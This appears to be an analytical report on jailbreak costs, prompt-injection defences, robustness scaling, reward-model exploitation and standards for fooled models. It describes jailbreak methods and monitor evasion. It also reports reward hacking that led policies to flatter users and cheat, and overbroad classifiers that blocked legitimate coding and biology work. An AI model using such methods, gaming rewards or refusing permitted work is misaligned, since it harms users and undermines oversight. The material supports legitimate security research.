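The estimate depends mainly on how many combinations an attacker must try. Against Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations worked, so the search is short. Under the break-even rule for attacks, an attacker who makes $1 per use would recover the $58 after 58 uses. For cyberattacks alone, the estimate for Grok was $24.

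The $14,000 for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound. If three in 1,000 combinations had worked, the researchers would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one. They found none, which shows that such jailbreaks are rare among combinations of these techniques, but some may still exist.

The expert's results suggest that a skilled attacker would pay less than even the low prices. The expert did not tailor the hand-built combinations to any one model, but more than three quarters of them worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones.

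FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every area tested. The technical report makes a weaker claim, because it counts a jailbreak as universal if it works in at least one of the five areas, and most of the jailbreaks found at random worked in only one.

### What the dollar figures leave out

The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Building it from scratch would add to the cost, so Timm and colleagues recommend using the figures to compare models, not as market prices. They did not check whether the answers were accurate, though Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that strong models lose little of their ability when jailbroken.

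On 600 answers that people had also labelled, the automated judges wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If they missed successes at that rate everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, below the 75% threshold. The true number of universal jailbreaks is therefore probably higher than the number reported. Timm and colleagues argue that this does not change the ranking of the models.

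A more serious limit is that the test was static, and many defences that passed static tests later failed against adaptive attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they cost more to run, but acknowledge that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately easier than it could be.

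Tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of attack can matter. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for it in any area. Some weeks earlier, the UK AI Security Institute's experts had found one that worked on every harmful cyber request OpenAI gave them, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI may have strengthened the safeguards between the two tests, so the results do not necessarily conflict. But when FAR.AI's test finds no universal jailbreak, experts may evidently still be able to find one.

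FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them. The July figures already describe older versions and don't carry over to newer ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has results for two models from November 2026. For requests about chemical weapons, a single jailbreak attempt had a 5.7% chance of success against Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 95% of the time against Gemini and 51% of the time against GPT. These figures can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices because they concern single answers, which are much easier to get than a universal jailbreak.

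### Account bans

A classifier judges one conversation at a time, but a provider can also look for patterns across many. This matters most against automated search, which makes many failed attempts. Davies and colleagues' search sent about 660,000 queries to Anthropic's classifier for only $330, and set off a large number of flags. They ran it on accounts that were exempt from bans, and they expect the flags would have got an ordinary account banned.

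Suppose half of those queries raise a flag and the provider closes an account after 100 flags. The attacker would use up 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, they would add $16,500 to a search that otherwise costs $330, so the bans would deter the attack far more than the price of the queries. An attacker with stolen or free accounts would pay less.

Such a rule can't be too strict, or it will ban honest users. If a classifier flags 5% of a biologist's harmless questions, the biologist will reach 100 flags after about 2,000 questions and lose the account. A provider can reduce this problem by tracking how an account's prompts change over time, or by having a person review the account before closing it. Bans also come too late to stop an attack that works on the first attempt, as a shared universal jailbreak may.

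### Fast patching

Developers can reduce how long a jailbreak works by finding it early and training their safeguards against it. Several pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute lists faster repair, better training and better monitoring among the reasons for recent progress, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

A patch works best against the exact attack that prompted it. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they collected because they expected companies to have blocked the original wording. The underlying techniques still worked on two of the four models. A patch can also protect only one subject. Their expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but found at least as many on the newer model in each of the other four areas.

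Broader patches also flag more harmless requests. In June 2026, someone reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then added a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of tests, according to F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026). The classifier also flagged some legitimate programming work.

Developers cannot enforce these defences once they have released a model's weights. *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI study of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, points out that a jailbreak for such a model keeps working indefinitely because the developer cannot change copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also switch off any separate classifier.

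### Limiting what a fooled model can do

A designer can limit the damage from prompt injection by assuming that the model will sometimes obey the wrong person. An attacker can steal data through an assistant only if the assistant reads text the attacker wrote, has access to private information and has some way to send that information out. Willison has called this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, however persuasive the attacker's text is.

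Removing any one of these abilities makes the assistant less useful. An assistant that reads web pages without access to private files can research a trip but can't check the dates against the user's calendar. One that reads email and files but can't send anything can draft a reply, which the user then has to send. Asking the user to approve every risky action keeps all three abilities, but people who see dozens of requests a day may approve them without reading them.

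A more flexible design separates the user's instructions from outside text, much as databases separate commands from data. CaMeL, a system described by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, works this way. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from the outside text but cannot take any action. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a set of rules before each action.

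Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Ana the report she requested in her last email. The program finds the email, has the second model extract the name of the report, looks up that file and sends it to Ana's address. Planted text in the email can't add a step or change the recipient, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The text could still make the second model extract the name of a different file. If Ana didn't have permission to see that file, a rule that she may receive only files she can already see would stop the message.

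CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of assistant tasks while guaranteeing that its rules held, compared with 84% for an assistant without the defence. The loss is modest on average but greater for some kinds of work. The design poorly suits requests such as "deal with this morning's email", because the right steps depend on the emails' contents. Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that is too strict blocks legitimate actions.

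The guarantee covers actions and the flow of data, but not the truth of what the assistant reports. If a web page contains a false claim or hidden text praising a product, the second model may still include it in a summary. The user would then have to notice the mistake.

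## Does greater capability make models harder to exploit?

Greater capability can expose a model to new attacks. GPT-4, for example, complied with requests encoded in Base64 that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not read. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, safety researchers often assumed that robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable and general. That hope is reasonable, since many attacks exploit plain mistakes, and a model that better understands what people want might be harder to mislead.

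### Comparing models

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether more capable models are harder to exploit, using data from a contest that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and all 22 models failed repeatedly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that the organisers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 leading models. A single attack per scenario made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. Ten attacks per scenario raised that rate to close to 100% for most models.

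The UK AI Security Institute compared the average success rate of such attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for about 10% of the variation in success rate (R² = 0.097). The more capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but with so few models, a relationship this weak could be due to chance. GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o and scores higher on capability tests, yet it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

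The data are limited because the models were all near the frontier, and a narrow range of ability makes any correlation harder to see. The attacks were also fixed, and some models faced attacks developed against them while others faced only attacks developed against other models.

Greater capability can even help the attacker if the other defences don't keep up. An attacker might talk to a strong model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot understand.

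### Three Claude models in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests, using two attacks. In one, a tree search, another language model wrote several versions of a request, kept the promising ones and revised them. In the other, the attacking model reworded the request once, using a persuasion technique. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful.

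| Model | Tree search, all attempts | Tree search, answered attempts | Persuasion, all attempts | Persuasion, answered attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to jailbreak overall. The size of the difference is uncertain, because Franco used a newer attacking model against it than against the other two. But Opus 4.8 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.1 if the verdict of one or two judges is enough to count a jailbreak as successful.

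Fable 5's advantage under tree search came mostly from not answering. It answered only 56% of the prompts across both attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. The test contained no harmless requests, so it could not measure how often Fable 5 would leave those unanswered too. The models also had different weak points. Attacks involving cybersecurity succeeded on 9.2% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and on about 1% or less against the two Fable models. Attacks involving psychological manipulation succeeded on 45.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1.

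Newer models have improved against fixed disguises such as encodings, split-up words and stock role-plays. In about 47,000 attempts on each model, these disguises worked 0.17% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5.

### A superhuman Go program

Go is a board game in which two players place stones and try to surround territory. KataGo, an open-source program, plays it far better than any person. In 2022, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation that had gone into training KataGo. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, although amateurs can beat it. KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups of stones, so the second program gets it to build one and then captures it, a method that people can also learn.

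Go should be a favourable case for robustness because the rules limit what an attacker can do, the program learns by playing against an opponent, and playing well in the worst case does not conflict with playing well on average. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether three defences could fix the weakness.

KataGo's developers had already tried the first defence by adding ring positions to its training, and the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the new KataGo, using 8% as much computation as the defence had taken, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Another adversary won 91% of its games in a different way, by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason.

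KataGo chooses each move by searching through possible continuations, and more search usually made it harder to beat. But an adversary with a larger ring won 56% of its games against a May 2024 version that used 65,536 search steps per move, far more than the roughly 64 needed for superhuman play.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth won 42% of its games even at 65,536 steps. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, which lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary.

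The retraining did increase the computation needed for an attack. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation, and finding new attacks during the nine rounds took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. But the defences generalised poorly, and variations on the ring that hardly matter to a person were different enough to beat KataGo again.

### Larger models and adversarial training

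Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of size from that of safety training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then attacked them with optimised suffixes. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another despite being more than 50 times larger. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

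Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. After training only on suffixes, they were also better than smaller models at resisting text inserted near the end of a prompt. The training did not reliably protect models of any size when the attacker put the text at the beginning.

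Scale has also helped image classifiers. One network with about a billion weights, adversarially trained on about 5 billion examples, reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and 83.9% clean accuracy. Earlier networks were more than ten percentage points less robust, according to Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*.

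### Longer reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether reasoning for longer before answering makes a model more robust. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were similar, at 15.6 to 16.8. Prompts that worked at one level also worked less often on models that reasoned longer, with success falling from 36% to 19%.

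The gains were clearest where the right answer was beyond dispute. In one test, the attacker inserted text into an arithmetic problem to make the model answer "42". In another, a web page contained instructions to output a particular word. In most of these settings, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

Longer reasoning gave models little protection against an attacking model that had up to 25 attempts to reword harmful requests. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often began by removing any sign of bad intent and asking for information that also has innocent uses. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but the model cannot work out by reasoning alone why someone wants the information. An attacker can also try to cut the reasoning short, which worked better against o1-mini than against o1-preview.

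Other tests found smaller gains. In the Gray Swan contest, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to o3-mini. One possible explanation, from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), is that extra reasoning helps most when an attack resembles the model's training data. If so, models that are already robust would gain the most.

The benefit may also depend on keeping the reasoning hidden. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning made small open models more robust if attackers saw only the answer, but less robust if they also saw the reasoning, since a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear.

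### Capable models as attackers

The strongest evidence that capability protects a model comes from *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025). In more than 600 pairings, one language model tried to jailbreak another, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. More capable targets were less vulnerable, with an R² of 0.83. This figure excludes four early Llama models, which were much more robust than their capability would predict, probably because of heavy safety training.

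Attackers also improved with capability, almost in a straight line, so success depended on the difference between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and converted each score p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Their typical trend was

log-odds of success ≈ 1.73 × (attacker's log-odds − target's log-odds) − 0.79

If the attacker and the target both score 60%, the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. If the target improves to 80%, the rate falls to about 8%. If instead the attacker improves to 80% and the target stays at 60%, the rate rises to about 71%.

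This helps explain why the UK AI Security Institute found so little correlation. Panfilov and colleagues tested models from very weak to very strong and gave them all the same safety instructions. Their best attacker scored only about 62%, so no attacker was as capable as the strongest targets. The results show that a model can become harder for a particular attacker to exploit as the model grows more capable, but not that it would be secure against an attacker that also improves.

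Attackers can improve just by switching to a newer open model. Removing a model's refusals took about 1,500 training examples, so each release of a stronger open model raises the risk to systems already in use. A model's success as an attacker correlated most strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology, which hints, but does not show, that persuasion matters.

An attacking model can also succeed without being as capable as its target. Franco attacked the Claude models with open models of 27 billion and 32 billion weights, run on local machines. About half of the tree search's apparent successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. Training a model specifically to attack, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, can make its attacks more effective.

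### When the attacker is a model in training

A model can also exploit another model during its own training. Developers cannot have people grade millions of answers, so they collect a smaller number of human comparisons and train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The usual loss is

loss = −log σ( R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer) )

where R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores.

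This second stage resembles an adversarial attack. PGD changes an image to raise a classifier's loss, and here the training changes the policy's weights to raise the reward model's score. The training reinforces high-scoring answers equally whether they are good or the reward model overrates them, so the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors without intending to deceive anyone. Once real improvements become hard to find, exploiting these errors may be the easiest remaining way to increase the score.

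Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this goes on. Human grading would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judgement. They had it label which answer was better in 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models on most of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and used the large one to check the true quality of the policy's answers.

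The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. In the simplest version, the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks the best. The true score followed

true score = d · (α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the policy's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 gives a true score of only 0.66, even though the small reward model gives that answer a higher score. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers and confirmed its prediction for 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, produced a similar rise and fall in the true score.

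The fall in quality requires something other than simple random error, such as a reward model that gives high scores to unusual answers the comparisons did not cover. If the reward model's errors varied as much as true quality and were unrelated to it, about half of each gain in score would be real, and quality would keep rising.

Gao and colleagues found that using a larger reward model or training it on more comparisons delayed the damage. A larger policy did not exploit the reward model more, and its true score peaked after it had moved nearly as far from its starting point as the smaller policy had. This is mild evidence against the idea that more capable models will always exploit their reward models more. But the study compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, and both are small by current standards.

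A deliberate search finds many more of these errors. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored poorly. The policy started from a model with 8 billion weights, yet it succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models, including one with 340 billion. Some of the highly rated answers had no punctuation or had random text in the middle. In a simulated test, the search succeeded on every new prompt, while ordinary training produced such answers only about 8% of the time, even when it continued well past its best point.

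Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the bad answers to the reward model's training data, labelled as the worse of each pair. After two rounds, their attack stopped working, and policies could train for three times as many steps before they began to exploit the reward model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found adversarially trained reward models harder to exploit. KataGo's history suggests that other kinds of search might still succeed.

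Learning to exploit a reward model in one task may affect behaviour in others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to exploit a reward model on programming tasks. The policy also began to flatter users more, although nobody had rewarded flattery. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an origin, and finds that R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, cheats on tasks much more.

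The same reasoning applies to a monitor that checks a model for bad behaviour. If developers penalise the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, training can reduce the alarms by making the behaviour better or by making bad behaviour harder to detect. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a monitor used only for a final check is safer, because the model gets no feedback from it. But some of the pressure to evade detection returns if developers keep adjusting the training until the monitor raises no alarms. The essay reports no experiments on monitors.

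### How to tell whether defence is gaining

Howe and colleagues propose comparing how fast the two sides' costs grow. They fix the attack success rate at, say, 2% and measure how much computation an attacker needs to reach it as the defender spends more on adversarial training. If the relationship is a power law,

attacker's computation ∝ (defender's computation)ˢ

then s shows who gains from an equal increase in spending. With s at 0.5, a defender who spends four times as much forces the attacker to spend only twice as much. With s above 1, the attacker's costs grow faster than the defender's.

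For every model size they tested, s was below 1, so attackers gained when both sides doubled their compute. s was even lower against kinds of attack that the training had not included. But larger models started from a better position, and if that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more compute than defending it. Nobody has shown that this holds for the largest current models, which have many more weights and do much more than classify text.

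To show convincingly that more capable models are harder to exploit, evaluators would need to use adaptive attacks that draw on the best models available at the time. They would also need to run the same attackers against the old and new models, which Franco did not do for Fable 5.1. For reward models, the equivalent evidence would be that stronger policies can train for longer before true quality, as judged by people or an independent judge, starts to fall.

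## What standard should a system that can be fooled have to meet?

No developer has shown that a capable language model can withstand every jailbreak, so a standard for such models has to specify which failures are acceptable. The United States had no agreed standard in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to shut down its newest public model, Claude Fable 5, three days after launch.

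### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It gave the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards and under the name Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that use it to find software flaws before criminals do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 came with classifiers meant to stop the public from using that ability.

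Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the classifiers and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the workaround to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the company says Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond.

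That evening the Commerce Department sent an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government never set out its reasons in one place. The directive cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the jailbreak as the reason and said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed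 us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied the refusal, and an official complained that the company had released the model knowing that a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic says that the government had approved the release.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers from the centre tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and found them extraordinarily strong.

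### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow. It amounted to asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Testers inside and outside the company had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

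When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In one case the Amazon researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If these results are right, the Amazon researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. But the results don't show how much more the technique could have produced. A stronger test would use the technique on code containing flaws that only Mythos 5 can find, and check whether the classifiers still let the answers through. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test.

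### How access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

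The main technical change was the classifier that Anthropic added to block the reported technique. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints about blocked coding tasks and basic biology questions. By November Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that the company calls equally strong. If both claims are right, many of the earlier blocks added nothing to safety.

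Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks to it quickly, and set aside computing power for government testing. These promises may matter more than the classifier, because they apply to jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

### No known jailbreak

The order to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model came close to a rule that no model may stay on the market with a known jailbreak. Officials were also reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. A rule against models with known jailbreaks is quick to apply, so officials who fear what a model can do don't have to leave it online while experts argue about how serious a jailbreak is.

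The number of known jailbreaks depends on how hard people have looked, so a model that nobody has attacked would pass this standard, while one whose developer invites thousands of hours of testing would probably fail. A competitor, or anyone else with one working prompt, could also get a product withdrawn. Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop all new releases across the industry. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, which supports the claim.

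A milder rule would let the model stay online if the developer repaired known jailbreaks within a set time. In the Fable 5 case, 18 days passed between the directive and the end of the controls, and much of that time was taken up by negotiation. Some jailbreaks would need longer deadlines than others, because a hurried patch can block a lot of legitimate work and still miss a reworded version of the attack.

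### No universal jailbreak

Anthropic's defence relied on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks, which is a sensible distinction for harms that take many steps. Suppose an attacker needs help with five stages of a project, and the chances of success at each stage are independent. A narrow jailbreak that works on each stage 30% of the time will work on all five about 0.2% of the time, while a universal jailbreak that works on each stage 90% of the time will work on all five about 59% of the time.

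Hacking can be different, because one serious flaw in widely used software may be all an attacker needs. A narrow jailbreak that gets a model to reveal such a flaw could do more damage than a universal one that gets it to reveal only what is already public. An attacker can also collect several narrow jailbreaks and use each where it works.

The rule also needs a definition of "universal jailbreak". FAR.AI and Anthropic have tested for universal jailbreaks with different numbers of questions and different pass marks, so a jailbreak could count as universal in one test but not in another. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are trying to agree on a definition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

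As far as anyone knew, Fable 5 met this standard in June. Anthropic expects someone to find universal jailbreaks for models like Fable 5 eventually, so a regulator would still have to decide what happens when someone does.

### A minimum cost to the attacker

A cost standard is based on the assumption that every safeguard will fail, and it measures how much work that takes. Regulators could require, for instance, that a skilled team with a stated budget fail to find a universal jailbreak. Fable 5 would probably have done well, since FAR.AI's test in July put the cost of finding one above $14,000. It would have done much worse if the standard had covered narrow jailbreaks, because one such as asking the model to fix flaws in some code costs almost nothing.

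The right minimum cost depends on the attacker. Having to spend $14,000 might discourage someone who wants to steal a few passwords, but it would hardly deter the military intelligence services named in the directive. The cost also falls sharply once someone publishes the method, so a cost standard has to cover how quickly the developer notices and blocks a jailbreak after the first person finds it.

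### A limit on added harm

The last of these standards compares what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model and what the same attacker could do without it. In July Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks that works this way, with levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score adds up ratings for:

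- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and the result is 0. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have scored high, but the same output today would score 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw.

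Anthropic's classifiers follow similar reasoning and sort requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended response of Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
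| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic places the Amazon technique in the safety margin, as routine defensive work. The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to place there, since Anthropic itself lists writing exploits as high-risk. Its argument that the jailbreak was minor therefore depends on the finding that weaker models could write the same code.

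Government officials were also reasoning about added harm. Nolan reports that one told Axios other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the capability of Mythos. Officials were worried about everything the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic pointed to what one technique had extracted. The worst case matters more if a narrow jailbreak is likely to lead to a broader one, and strong models do keep most of their ability when jailbroken. But a government that considers only what the underlying model can do gives its developer no credit for safeguards that work.

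This standard comes closest to what regulators care about, but it is the hardest to apply. Someone has to decide which tools count as already available, and for whom. A flaw that an expert could find with an ordinary scanner may be out of reach for a beginner, and Anthropic's draft gives the most weight to jailbreaks that help experts. If every developer may add a little to what the others already allow, the total can also grow a great deal without any single release breaking the rule. In this case, the company that made the model ran the comparison, which is a good reason to have someone else repeat it.

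A full assessment would also count benefits. Lawfare argues for a formal process that weighs a release's benefits against its risks, and reports that some security experts worry the ban would keep defenders from using the newest models.

### Models whose weights anyone can download

Rules about jailbreaks mean little for an open model, because users can remove its safeguards. It would always have a known jailbreak, which would usually be universal and take little effort to use. Applied literally, the first three standards would ban every capable open model.

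A limit on added harm can still work if evaluators remove the model's refusals and test it before release. The Commerce Department could cut off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that US export rules also exempt software already in wide circulation.

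Once an attacker can download a model with a certain ability, they gain little from a jailbreak that unlocks the same ability in a closed model. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the Amazon findings, belongs to a series whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has published.

Strict rules for closed models can also push users towards open ones. After the shutdown, politicians in France and Britain complained about depending on technology that another government could switch off. Running an open model on a country's own computers avoids that risk, but the developer can't repair that copy later.

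### Buying time

If open models eventually catch up, safeguards on closed models can only delay misuse. The UK AI Security Institute considers the delay worthwhile because it gives others time to prepare. In late 2025 it estimated that the leading open models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

The time gained is roughly

time bought = the shorter of (time until the safeguards fail, time until an unprotected model catches up)

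If the gap is six months, safeguards that fail after two months gain two months, while safeguards that would have lasted two years gain only six months. The formula assumes that safeguards fail for everyone at once. In practice, they may keep most people out long after the first expert gets through, unless that expert publishes the method.

The delay is useful only if defenders use it to prepare. Anthropic is trying to help them do so through Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access to Mythos. It began in April with 12 partners whose software supports important American infrastructure, and soon added about 40 more companies. They could find and repair flaws while the public had no access to an equally capable model. A delay helps less against harms that take years to prepare for, such as an engineered disease, because six months may be enough to patch a program but not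 to stockpile a new vaccine.

The suspension of Fable 5 did not fit this argument well. It kept the model from attackers for 18 days, but it also took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from defenders, while the weaker models that had reproduced the findings stayed online. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. A suspension makes more sense if the jailbreak exposes a capability that no other model has and the developer can fix the vulnerability while the model is offline.

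### What existing rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement for adversarial robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks that include adversarial examples and data poisoning. It sets no minimum for robust accuracy or for the effort an attack must take.

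The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. General-purpose models like Fable 5 come under other articles, which have required developers of the most capable ones to carry out and document adversarial testing since August 2025.

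What counts as appropriate depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple way to estimate it. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. If all errors cost the same, and attacks always fool the ordinary model but give the robust one no extra trouble, the robust model is worth using when

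z < A · p

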